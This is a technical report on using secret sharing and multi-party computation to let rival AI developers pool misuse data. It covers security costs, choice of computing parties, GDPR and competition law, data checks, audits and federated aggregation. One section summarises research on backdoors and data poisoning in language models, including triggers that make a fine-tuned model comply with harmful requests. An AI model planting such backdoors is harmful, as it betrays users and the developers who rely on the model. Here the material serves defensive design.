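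In the basic scheme, a failed check stops the run without showing who cheated, so a malicious party can still deny everyone else the result. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) adds a semi-honest third party that can identify cheating servers and open their shares to the others, so the run can continue. This works if at most *n* − 2 of the *n* servers cheat. If *n* − 1 cheated, opening their shares would let the last server rebuild the data, so the protocol stops.

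### The price of checking

Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, measured how much time and traffic malicious security added to one job. Three servers averaged the updates that two data owners had made to an image classifier with 1.7 million weights. With at most one corrupt server, protection against malicious behaviour raised the total time from 1,149 to 1,522 seconds, a factor of 1.3. With up to two corrupt servers, the time rose from 1,370 to 6,234 seconds, a factor of 4.6. Nearly all the extra traffic was in the offline phase, where traffic rose from 31 to 286 gigabytes because the servers had to prepare random numbers with tags.

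These ratios understate how much malicious security slowed the job, because all four runs used a slow method for accepting data, in which the servers first prepare random masks. Yuca and colleagues also let data owners make their own shares, but only in the semi-honest protocols. The job then took 20.5 seconds with an honest majority and 25.5 seconds without one. Malicious security took 74 times as long as this with an honest majority and 244 times as long without one. *Leveraging Multi-Party Computation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Jiang, 2026) addresses the same bottleneck with a two-server protocol in which the data owners help to make the tags.

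Averaging involves very little multiplication, so the ratios for training could be quite different. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* reports a roughly tenfold gap between SPDZ-style protocols and those with weaker guarantees. *SecDVA* (2026) calls end-to-end two-party training and evaluation with malicious security impractical for realistic applications, especially with large models. Developers who worry about cheating would therefore do better to find a third organisation they trust and use a protocol that assumes an honest majority. If they cannot agree on one, they may have to keep the job small.

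### Trust in the dealer

A developer might run its own SPDZ computing party to avoid trusting anyone else. It would lose that advantage if it accepted triples from a dealer, because the dealer and a single computing party could together recover the data.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses a dealer in a two-party system that checks whether small changes to an input could alter a model's answer. The paper assumes that the dealer colludes with neither party, and suggests replacing it with trusted hardware or a protocol that the two parties run themselves. Trusted hardware would mean relying on its manufacturer instead.

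A malicious dealer can also spoil the result by handing out triples in which c is not the product of a and b. The parties can catch this by using up one triple to test another, which roughly doubles the number they need. This test does not detect whether the dealer has given its random numbers to someone else.

### Who could hold the shares

The computing parties should have as little in common as possible, because anyone who gains access to enough of them at once can recover the data. Yuca and colleagues, who treat cars as the data owners, suggest using the vehicle manufacturer, a mobility provider and an independent service provider. Independent organisations are hard to find, and even in this list the mobility provider may depend on the manufacturer for much of its business.

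AI developers could run the computers themselves, or ask a government institute (such as the UK AI Security Institute), a non-profit or a cloud firm to run them. *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes two ways to use outsiders. In the delegated model a trusted provider does the computing, and in the hybrid model the organisation runs one server while a provider runs the other. Delegation protects the data only if the provider does not control enough shares to reconstruct the data.

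Investment ties rule out some obvious pairs of computing parties. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so these developers are not very independent of their main cloud suppliers. Google also competes with the other developers. The Frontier Model Forum would be convenient, but it belongs to the same firms. A university or charity with other sources of income would be more independent but would probably have weaker security than a large company.

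Shared hosting can undo a careful choice of operators. If a non-profit and a government institute rent machines from the same cloud firm, that firm may be able to read both sets of shares from memory. The ICO warns about parties that use the same infrastructure. At least one party should own its machines, or each should use a different provider.

Shared software is harder to avoid, because the parties' programs have to exchange exactly matching messages, so the parties will probably all install the same library. Hidden code that sends shares elsewhere would then affect every party. Each party can reduce this risk by reviewing the code, compiling its own copy, and blocking connections to machines outside the protocol. Separately written versions would be safer still, but few groups could afford them.

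A court or a security agency could order several parties to hand over their shares. Two American developers are subject to the same federal courts, so adding a second one gives little protection against such an order. Using an American cloud firm's data centre in Ireland gives little protection either, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that such firms store abroad. A government institute may resist commercial pressure, but it belongs to a state whose other agencies could want the records.

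Shares can be stolen for as long as they exist. A thief who copies A's share in January and B's in June can add them to recover the secret. To prevent this, the parties can refresh their shares regularly. In the first example, A held 917 and B held 125, which made 42. To refresh them, the parties agree on a random number, say 300, which A adds and B subtracts. Their new shares, 217 and 825, still make 42, but the stolen 917 and the new 825 make 742. The parties must delete the old shares and the random number. Refreshing does not help against a thief who is inside both systems at once.

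If a pool's members will not run the computers themselves, three reasonable computing parties might be a government institute, a university with its own machines, and a cloud firm based in another country. The distance between the sites will slow the computation.

### Why collusion leaves no trace

If parties secretly combine their shares, the other participants cannot detect it from the protocol's messages or its result, because the messages are normal and the result is correct. Authentication tags do not help either, because they can only be used to check what a party sends, not what it has copied.

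A contract can forbid collusion and set damages, but the data owner can claim them only after discovering the breach. The ICO also recommends access controls, logging and audits. Logs can show that an employee copied a file of shares, provided that employee could not edit them. An auditor can check that the parties deleted the shares after the run, but cannot rule out that someone copied them earlier. These measures work much better against a few disloyal employees than against two organisations whose managers have agreed to collude. More generally, Wiewiórowski writes in *Secure multi-party computation*, a post on the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) website, that security also depends on governance and the quality of the implementation.

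If the parties are in separate jurisdictions, no single court order can force them all to hand over their shares unless the governments cooperate. This does little to stop companies from colluding voluntarily, and can make it harder to sue them.

### Whether shares are personal data

A single share reveals nothing, but whether it falls outside the GDPR also depends on who could put the shares together. IAPP's *Multiparty computation as supplementary measure and potential data anonymization tool* supports the view that it does fall outside, noting that the fragments contain no usable information in themselves.

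The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided the leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the people concerned. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. But the Board still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the data were personal for the Board when it collected them. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to tell its users which parties receive shares of their conversations, even if none of those parties can read them.

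The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) make it harder to treat shares as anonymous. Under the draft, an organisation that processes data on another's behalf must judge whether the data is anonymous from the other organisation's point of view. A computing party that only runs the agreed program for the developers would therefore be handling personal data, even if its shares look random.

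A computing party that sets its own purposes can judge from its own position whether the data is anonymous, but it must consider every means it is reasonably likely to use to identify people, including help from others. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one, and it warns against relying on a lack of motive. It also counts legal powers to obtain missing information as a likely means, and lists intelligence agencies and criminals among those who might identify someone. A promise not to collude would therefore not be enough to make shares anonymous. Separate machines, prompt deletion and independent owners would strengthen the case for anonymity.

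The law here is still unsettled. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026), the European Commission put its own reading of the ruling into a proposed regulation, but the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this approach in February 2026. Wiewiórowski asks who is legally in charge of the data when nobody can see them. An older ruling, which the EDPB cites, may partly answer this. It held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for personal data without having access to them if it helps decide why and how they are processed. Three developers who jointly design a detector would probably meet that test.

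Developers should therefore plan as if shares are personal data. Secret sharing still helps them comply, since the ICO accepts it as a way to show that they protect data and disclose no more than necessary. But if shares are personal data, placing a computing party outside the EU, which helps guard against court orders, may trigger the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

### Competition law

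Competition authorities worry that rivals who exchange sensitive information will compete less. Such an exchange can be illegal under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and section 1 of the US Sherman Act, even if the firms never agree on prices. Hiding the inputs removes part of the problem. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the combined result, and suggest that an independent third party could manage the pool. Secret sharing can limit what members see in the same way, without a manager who can read all the data.

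Secret sharing does not make a harmful result lawful. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data and that the recommendations reduced competition between them. The alleged harm did not require landlords to see one another's records, and the recommendations would have been the same if secret sharing had hidden the records from RealPage too.

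A detector for malware requests is much less worrying than a tool for setting rents. Joint statistics on prices, costs or customer numbers would be riskier, especially if the pool has only two members, because each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. An agreement to turn away the same customers could look like a boycott, and smaller developers might complain if the pool shut them out of a detector they needed. The members should therefore agree on a narrow output and each decide for itself how to act on it. They should also keep a copy of the exact program they ran, since it may be their best evidence of what they did and did not exchange.

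## Submitting data that nobody else can inspect

Once the members have chosen the computing parties and a program, each data owner has to turn its records into numbers the program can use. Nobody can open the combined file to fix it afterwards, so the owners must agree on the details beforehand and each must find its own mistakes.

### Preparing the records

The owners begin with a schema, which lists each record's fields and their allowed values. For the joint misuse detector, a record might consist of the text of one conversation, a category of abuse, and a label that is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The label definitions are harder to agree on. One developer may label a conversation harmful because it later banned the account, while another does so only if the request itself broke its rules. Both would submit valid labels, but the detector would learn a mixture of the two definitions.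 The owners can find such differences early by having each company's investigators label the same few hundred invented conversations.

They also need a common tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Each developer has its own, and the same number stands for different text in different tokenisers. The obvious choice is the tokeniser of whichever public pretrained model they plan to fine-tune.

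The next step is a rehearsal on invented data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that included one, run by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor, instead of secret sharing, but the preparation would be similar. Each side published a fabricated version of its model or test questions, in the same format as the real one. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using these mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code before the real material entered the enclave. That material was itself a stand-in, consisting of the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, of which the transfer and computation took only 71 seconds. Three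 competitors with real data would probably need far longer to agree. Their invented records should include awkward cases, such as empty conversations, unusual alphabets and very long texts.

Each owner then cleans its own data by removing names and account numbers that the detector does not need, checking labels and deleting duplicates. But it cannot see duplicates held by other owners. If one person sent the same prompt to three companies, the pool will contain it three times. If copies end up in both the training data and the test data, the detector will look better than it is. The computing parties can search for exact copies on shares, with extra computation, but this search will miss copies that differ by even one word.

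The owner encodes a conversation by replacing its text with token numbers. It can also look up each token's vector in the public model's first layer and secret-share the vectors. The computing parties then do not have to do the lookup in secret, but the submission is much larger. In RoBERTa-large, each token becomes 1,024 numbers, so a share of a 128-token conversation is a megabyte, compared with a kilobyte for the token numbers.

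Finally, the owner splits the numbers, sends each computing party its share over a separate encrypted connection, and publishes a commitment, which is a short string calculated from the data and a random number. Nobody can work out the data from the commitment, and the owner cannot later find different data that match it.

### What stays public

The computing parties usually know how many records each owner submitted and how long each one is, because these determine how much computation they do. In *VeilTune*, Xie and colleagues make the lengths public and use them to save time. If a batch contains conversations of 20, 40 and 120 tokens, the usual method pads them all to 120 and processes 360 positions. *VeilTune* joins the real tokens together and processes 180 positions in most of its layers. Padding every conversation to a fixed 128 tokens would hide the lengths but require processing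 384 positions.

The number of records can embarrass a developer, because a rival or a journalist might take a large number of incidents as evidence of a badly protected model. It could equally mean that the developer looks harder for misuse. The lengths of the records can reveal which attacks users have tried. If a jailbreak of exactly 1,347 tokens is circulating online and a developer submits several records of that length, its users have probably tried it. If the developer submits records in date order, their order can also reveal when a wave of abuse began.

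A reasonable compromise is to shuffle the records and pad them to one of a few standard lengths. Owners can hide how many records they have by all submitting the same number, adding dummy records where necessary. Each record carries a secret weight, 1 for real and 0 for dummy, so the dummies do not affect training, though they take as long to process as real records.

### Correct arithmetic on bad data

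MPC guarantees that the parties run the agreed program on the numbers they receive. The authentication tags stop a malicious computing party from altering a number, but they don't detect a number that was already wrong when its owner shared it. Most wrong labels are probably honest mistakes, but deliberate poisoning is harder to find.

In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) measured how much damage one dishonest data owner can do. They divided images of handwritten 1s and 7s among 20 owners and trained a simple classifier on secret shares of the images. One owner added 100 doctored images to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for every test image that contained the trigger, but it was still right on about 99% of ordinary images, so a normal accuracy test would not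 have revealed the backdoor.

One owner's records make up a smaller fraction of a large language model's training data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this fraction hardly affects whether poisoning works. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

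A second set of experiments is closer to what a pool would do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These backdoors were simple, and the study did not test whether they survive the safety training that developers normally do after pretraining. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The figure of 250 therefore cannot serve as a threshold for a misuse detector. But the results suggest that developers cannot make a pool safe just by adding honest members to dilute the bad data.

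### Checking values without reading them

The parties can at least reject impossible values. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an age above 200. For the detector, the parties would check that every token number exists in the tokeniser and that every label is 0 or 1. Without this check, an owner could submit a label of 1,000 and give one record roughly a thousand times its proper influence on a training step. Checking a label *b* takes one multiplication, since *b* × (1 − *b*) is 0 only when *b* is 0 or 1.

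Checking that values fall within a range requires comparisons, which are slow on shares. Chang and colleagues instead have each owner supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. This is faster because the owner knows the data and can supply the intermediate steps, such as the binary digits of each number, for the others to verify. With two owners and 100,000 values each, range checks took 3 to 5 seconds with proofs and 35 to 103 seconds on shares. With ten owners, they took 31 to 44 seconds with proofs and from 43 minutes to about two hours on shares. Another quick check confirms that the proof and the shares contain the same data.

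Owners can also prove statistics about their data, such as an average or the number of records in each category. For two banks with 41,188 customer records each, a full set of range checks and statistical tests took 29 seconds. Chang and colleagues measured how much corruption such tests would detect by shifting values in a simulated dataset by one. The test that compared the number of values in each category detected the changes when about 5% of the data had been altered, and the tests of averages detected them at about 10%. An owner who hid 250 poisoned records among 20,000 would alter only 1.25% of the data, and could choose records that left the statistics unchanged.

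Honest data can also fail such tests, since a company that sells a coding assistant will have more malware requests than one that runs a companion chatbot. Each test also reveals whether the data passed, so a rival could gradually work out a secret average by requesting many tests. Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or agreeing on a list of permitted ones. In their design, owners must load their data before they learn which tests the others have chosen, so they cannot adjust the data to pass.

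If the owners can tolerate a little disclosure, an auditor can read a random sample of the records. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for secret benchmarks. The owner commits to each record separately, the auditor picks 100 at random, and the owner reveals those. If more than 5% of the records are bad, the chance that all 100 are good is at most 0.6%. This is the only one of these checks in which a person looks at the content. It works well against widespread errors but is much weaker against a backdoor. If 250 out of 100,000 records are poisoned, the sample has only a 22% chance of containing any of them, and the auditor might not recognise a poisoned record.

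### Commitments and later audits

A commitment stops an owner from replacing their data with a cleaner set when someone investigates, though it does not show that the data are good. This requires a way to check that the secret-shared data match the commitment. Recalculating an ordinary commitment on shares is slow, so *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses a polynomial instead.

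Suppose an owner's data are the numbers 3, 5 and 2. The owner commits to the polynomial 3*x* + 5*x*² + 2*x*³. After it has submitted its shares, the computing parties pick a random value for *x*, say 10, and calculate 3 × 10 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,530, which is 536 modulo 997. They can do this without exchanging messages because the multipliers are public. They then open the result, hidden under a random mask, and the owner proves that its committed polynomial gives the same value. If the owner had submitted 3, 6 and 2 instead, the result would have been 636 and the proof would have failed. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than three points, so a cheating owner has at most a 3 in 997 chance of passing the check, and almost no chance with a modulus of realistic size.

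This method added 5 seconds to the 119 seconds it took to train a small model on shares, while a standard hash function would have added 545 seconds. For BERT, a language model with 85 million parameters, it added 11 minutes to an estimated 5.4 days of training. These figures are for three semi-honest parties on a fast local network.

If the detector later misses an obvious attack, the members can start an audit. The owners submit their data again, the parties check it against the commitments, and a program estimates whose data caused the mistake. Lycklama and colleagues partly retrain the model to remove the influence of one owner's data at a time, then check whether the mistake goes away. The audit also runs on shares, so it can identify an owner without revealing that owner's records.

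An owner may say that it no longer has the data. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the commitment cannot resolve this, because nobody can recover the data from it. The members' contract could treat missing data as a failed audit. But a developer may have to delete conversations when users ask, so the contract would need an exception, which a dishonest owner could exploit.

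### Testing whole contributions

The members can also measure how each owner's data affect the result. They train the detector once on all the data and once more for each owner with that owner's data left out, then compare the scores on a shared, held-out validation set. With three owners, this takes four training runs instead of one. The comparison can expose a contribution that does widespread damage, but it will probably miss a backdoor, because the validation set is unlikely to contain the trigger. An owner's data may also fail to raise the score because they are unusual and the validation set does not represent them.

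The SafeNet design of Chaudhari and colleagues limits what a dishonest owner can do, so it does not depend on finding every bad record. Each owner trains its own model in the ordinary way and submits shares of the model, along with a tenth of its data for a common validation set. The computing parties reject models that score below a threshold on that set. The remaining models vote on each new input, so an owner gets only one vote however it poisons its data. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the backdoor never worked when nine or fewer of the 20 owners were dishonest.

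This also speeds up training. For one small image network, SafeNet was 39 times faster than ordinary training on shares with four computing parties. Prediction was slower, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the parties had to run every model. When the owners started from the same public model and retrained only its last layer, prediction took 1.62 times as long as with a single model.

Voting is a poor fit for three AI developers, however. If the two honest detectors each make independent mistakes on 10% of conversations and the dishonest one always votes for the wrong answer, the vote is right only when both honest detectors are right. That happens 81% of the time, so either honest detector would do better alone. Voting also works against the purpose of pooling, because if only one developer has met a new kind of fraud, the other two detectors will usually outvote the one that recognises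 it. Chaudhari and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the owners' data became less alike, and they suggest switching to ordinary joint training if the ensemble scores badly.

The developers could instead flag a conversation if any detector flags it. A dishonest owner could not then hide an attack that another detector recognises, but could cause false alarms.

### Three owners and 1,000 flipped labels

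Suppose owners A, B and C each submit 20,000 conversations, half of them harmful, and C has flipped 5% of its labels at random. For simplicity, assume that all the other labels are right and that the three sets are equally difficult. The pool then contains 1,000 wrong labels among 60,000.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Range and format | C passes, because every label is still 0 or 1 |
| Proportion of harmful records | C passes, because it flipped about as many labels in each direction |
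| Commitment | C passes, because it committed to the flipped labels |
| Auditor reads 100 of C's records | The auditor finds about five wrong labels, and has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one |
| Training again without C | The score may even fall, because 95% of C's labels are right |
| C's own detector on the validation set | C probably passes, because a few random errors do little harm |
| A's and B's detectors on C's records | Both score noticeably lower than on each other's records |

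The last check works because it tests C's labels directly. Suppose A's and B's detectors are each right about 95% of conversations. On C's records, they will agree with the label only about 90.5% of the time, because they will usually contradict the flipped labels. With 1,000 records from each owner, a gap of 4.5 points is too large to be chance. The computing parties should pick these records at random after submission, because otherwise C could offer only its clean ones. The check requires 4,000 predictions on shares, far less work than another training run.

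The gap could also mean that C's conversations are harder to judge, so the members would need an auditor to read some of them before accusing anyone.

Suppose instead that C marked 1,000 examples of one kind of attack as harmless. The proportion of records labeled harmful falls from 50% to 45%, which would be suspicious only if the members expected all three companies to have the same proportion. If A and B know this attack, their detectors will contradict C's labels as before. If only C has seen it, their detectors will probably miss it and classify the conversations as harmless, matching C's labels. The pool needs C's data most for attacks that only C has seen, and only someone who read the conversations could correct the labels. Even that reader would have to trust that the conversations took place, because C chose what to submit and could have made them up.

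## Computing only sums: incident totals and model updates

The computing parties can add the shares they receive without exchanging messages, which makes addition the least demanding operation they can perform. Addition alone is enough to produce joint incident statistics. It also supports one way of training a shared model, in which each owner trains on its own machines and the computing parties only add up the resulting model updates.

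### Three incident counts, two computing parties

Suppose three developers want to know how many requests for malware they blocked in total last month. Their counts are 120, 45 and 210. Each developer splits its count into two shares modulo 1,000 and sends one to computing party A and the other to computing party B.

| | Count | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 120 | 640 | 480 |
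| Developer 2 | 45 | 913 | 132 |
| Developer 3 | 210 | 377 | 833 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 375 | 930 | 445 |

Each party adds up its own column and publishes the result. Anyone can then add the two sums, 930 and 445, to get 1,375, which is 375 modulo 1,000. A's sum is random, and B's is the total minus A's sum, modulo 1,000, so publishing both reveals nothing beyond the total.

The work is trivial for any computer. A table of 50 kinds of abuse over 12 months has 600 entries, so with 64-bit numbers each developer sends less than 5 kilobytes to each party. The modulus must be larger than any possible total, because a true total of 1,375 would also have come out as 375.

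Sums can produce other statistics. If the developers also total their conversations, they can divide total incidents by total conversations to get a pooled rate of abuse. If each submits its number of fraud cases, the sum of its losses and the sum of the squared losses, the totals give the average loss and its standard deviation. But finding the largest loss requires comparisons, and counting distinct offenders requires matching accounts across developers, because a sum would count someone three times if all three developers had banned them. Someone who compares two totals may also be able to work out one owner's number.

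### Payrolls in Boston

Employers in Boston have used almost the same protocol to measure pay gaps. The city wanted better figures than the census could provide. Local businesses supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if they handed over payroll data. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) report in *PETs in Practice* that the outside organisations that might have held the data also feared lawsuits. Boston University offered multi-party computation as a solution.

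*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked. Each employer added up its employees' pay by gender and job category and hid each sum by adding a random number. It sent the masked sums and the random numbers to a server at the university, encrypting the random numbers so that only the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which ran the study, could read them. The server added up the masked sums. The Council decrypted the random numbers, added them up, and subtracted the results from the server's totals to get the true totals. A masked sum and its random number are two additive shares, so the university and the Council were the two computing parties. The server would not release a result for fewer than five employers.

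About 40 employers took part in 2015, about 70 in 2016 and 114 in 2017. The 114 employers had 166,705 employees, roughly 16% of the area's workforce, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, and black women earned 52. In 2025, Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* announced that the state had chosen the university to build the platform for statewide wage reports, which will cover employers with 100 or more staff.

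Most of the difficulties had little to do with cryptography. The project took two years to reach its first data collection because the university had to win over the employers and build something that non-technical staff could use in a web browser. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that this work took far more resources than the computation. Some employers still demanded a non-disclosure agreement, although the masked data contained no meaningful information. Lapets and colleagues argue that contributors would benefit more from a "non-collusion agreement" with enforceable civil penalties.

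The team had also considered an existing service with three servers outside the United States. One objection was that American employers might not know what remedies they had if the operators colluded. AI developers who choose foreign computing parties would have the same doubt.

One employer's wrong figure could also spoil a total without anyone being able to see whose it was. The web form therefore flagged suspicious entries, and employers could resubmit until the session closed. The organisers could not add or change a question once a session had started.

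The same software failed in a different way in March 2018, when nine companies used it to total their spending on local minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the software's limit of 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion. The team saved the session by converting everyone's shares to a larger modulus, 2⁴⁰, without opening them. In doing so, it learned that this company's figure was above the old limit, though Lapets and colleagues note that the company's public earnings reports already implied this. AI developers can avoid this problem by choosing a large enough modulus at the start.

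### Cyber losses at seven companies

MIT's SCRAM platform more closely resembles AI incident reporting. It pooled data on 50 security incidents from seven large companies, which averaged 50,000 employees. The researchers wanted to know which missing defences, out of a standard list of nearly 200, had cost the most.

Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* explains that SCRAM combined multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption. Each company submitted encrypted data, and the system could decrypt the result only if every company used its own key. Any company could therefore block the release of a result, whereas in Boston the university and the Council could have finished the computation without further consent from the employers.

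MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that three kinds of failure had each cost more than $1 million in total. One was communication over unauthorised network ports, even though every company said it had blocked them. A total cannot show whether the companies were wrong about their defences or the attackers had found a way round them, so someone would have to read the incident reports to find out.

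The sample was also too small to estimate the financial loss from the failure of any particular defence. The researchers wanted 70 or 80 companies for that. A later SCRAM survey of American municipalities had 84 responses. In *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, a lecture based on this work, Weitzner (2024) estimated that a municipality with average security had a 1.6% yearly chance of losing about $158,000, for an expected loss of $2,523 a year. There are far fewer than 70 frontier AI developers. This matters little for common kinds of misuse, because each developer has many cases, but a pool might contain only a handful of the most serious incidents.

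### Billions of browser reports

The largest deployments collect usage statistics from individual people, using protocols descended from Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh developed at Stanford. A browser splits each measurement into two shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different operators. Each server adds up the shares it receives. The browser also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the measurement is valid, which prevents a user from reporting an impossible value, such as a billion crashes. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this kind of protocol. Individual measurements stay hidden as long as one server is honest, but a dishonest server could corrupt the total by publishing a false sum.

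Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) describes a first trial in Firefox that used only data Mozilla already collected openly and did not consider sensitive. This let the engineers check the new system's results against the old ones. Developers could test a new pool the same way by first totalling figures they have all published.

In 2020 ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt web certificates, built a Prio service to show health authorities how well Covid exposure-notification apps were working. It processed more than 12 billion measurements. ISRG's present service, Divvi Up, has handled over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, sometimes over 450 million in a week, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026). Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest barrier for earlier projects was finding an independent organisation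 willing to run the second server, which ISRG now does as a service. Three AI developers who wanted only incident totals could probably hire such an operator and would not need to design any cryptography.

Boston and SCRAM are the better evidence on whether rival companies will take part, and the companies did once someone had spent a long time explaining the method. They tell us little about training, because the contributors submitted small tables and the computing parties did little more than add. Divvi Up achieves its scale by supporting only sums, counts and histograms, and Jones and Geoghegan call general-purpose MPC far too resource-intensive for that volume of data. Training a detector on secret-shared data would take billions of multiplications and comparisons.

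### Adding up model updates

Federated learning avoids most of that work by leaving the training to the data owners. A coordinator sends every owner the current model. Each owner trains it on its own records for a while and returns an update, which lists the change in each weight. The coordinator averages the updates and applies the result to the model, then repeats the process for many rounds. The records never leave the owner, and the training runs at ordinary speed on ordinary hardware.

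However, an update can reveal the records used to compute it. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that reconstruct training examples from updates. In the simplest case, one division recovers the input. Suppose part of a model computes *wx* + *b*, where *x* is the private input. Training on one example changes *b* in proportion to an error signal and *w* in proportion to that signal times *x*. If the signal is 0.2 and *x* is 7, then *b* changes by 0.2 and *w* by 1.4 (before scaling by the learning rate), and dividing 1.4 by 0.2 gives 7.

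Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. The owners could send shares of their updates to two computing parties, as they did with the incident counts. A system called ELSA works this way. The best-known version, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, needs only one coordinator, because the owners hide their updates under random masks that cancel out when the updates are added.

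Suppose the three developers' updates to one weight are 0.12, −0.05 and 0.08, which they store in hundredths as 12, −5 and 8. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the coordinator does not know. Developers 1 and 2 choose 431, developers 1 and 3 choose 268, and developers 2 and 3 choose 705. In each pair, the lower-numbered developer adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

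| Developer | Update | Calculation | Number sent (modulo 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 + 431 + 268 | 711 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 − 431 + 705 | 269 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 − 268 − 705 | 35 |
| Sum | 15 | | 15 |

The coordinator adds 711, 269 and 35 to get 1,015, which is 15 modulo 1,000. The average update is therefore 0.05. Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so none of them affects the sum.

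For a real update with millions of weights, each pair of owners agrees on one short seed and uses it to generate a mask for every weight. If the owners have different numbers of records, each multiplies its update by its record count before masking it. The coordinator then divides the sum by the total record count, which it can obtain by summing the masked counts.

The masked update is the same size as the original if both use the same number of bits. With 10 million weights at 32 bits each, an owner sends 40 megabytes per round and can train on thousands of records between rounds. Longer gaps between rounds reduce traffic but let the owners' models diverge, especially if the companies see different kinds of misuse.

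### When an owner drops out

If developer 3 disconnects before sending its 35, the coordinator has only 711 + 269 = 980. That total still contains the masks 268 and 705, which no longer cancel. Each owner therefore secret-shares the key behind its seeds among all the owners beforehand. The others can then combine their shares of developer 3's key, recover the two masks and subtract them. This leaves 980 − 973 = 7, the sum of 12 and −5.

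This repair would let a dishonest coordinator claim that developer 3 had disconnected, obtain the pairwise masks 268 and 705, and use them to unmask the 35 it had in fact received. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each owner add an individual mask and secret-share the seed for that mask too. If developer 3's individual mask is 550, it sends 585 instead of 35, and removing the pairwise masks leaves only 558. For each owner, the others help remove the pairwise masks if it dropped out or the individual mask if it did not, but they must never do both.

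This repair procedure was designed for phones, which often disconnect. Three companies with reliable servers would do better to wait and run the round again. If they repaired the round instead, developer 1 could subtract its own update of 12 from the total of 7 and learn developer 2's update exactly.

### Averaging adapters

Owners who fine-tune a large language model usually freeze it and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The most common kind, LoRA, changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. Secure aggregation can average the owners' *B* matrices and *A* matrices separately, but multiplying those two averages generally gives a different result from averaging the owners' products. To see this with single numbers instead of matrices, suppose one owner has *B* = 2 and *A* = 3, and another has *B* = 4 and *A* = 1. Their products are 6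 and 4, which average 5, but the averages of *B* and *A* are 3 and 2, whose product is 6.

The owners can avoid this error by submitting the full products, but for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, each owner would then send 1,048,576 numbers instead of 16,384. They could instead fix the same random *A* for everyone and train only *B*. The average is then exact and each owner sends only 8,192 numbers, though the adapter can represent fewer changes to the model.

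### What the owners can still see

Secure aggregation gives every data owner the current model. This is acceptable if the developers are fine-tuning a public model, as they probably would be for a misuse detector. But a developer could not fine-tune its own unreleased model on a rival's records this way without giving the rival that model.

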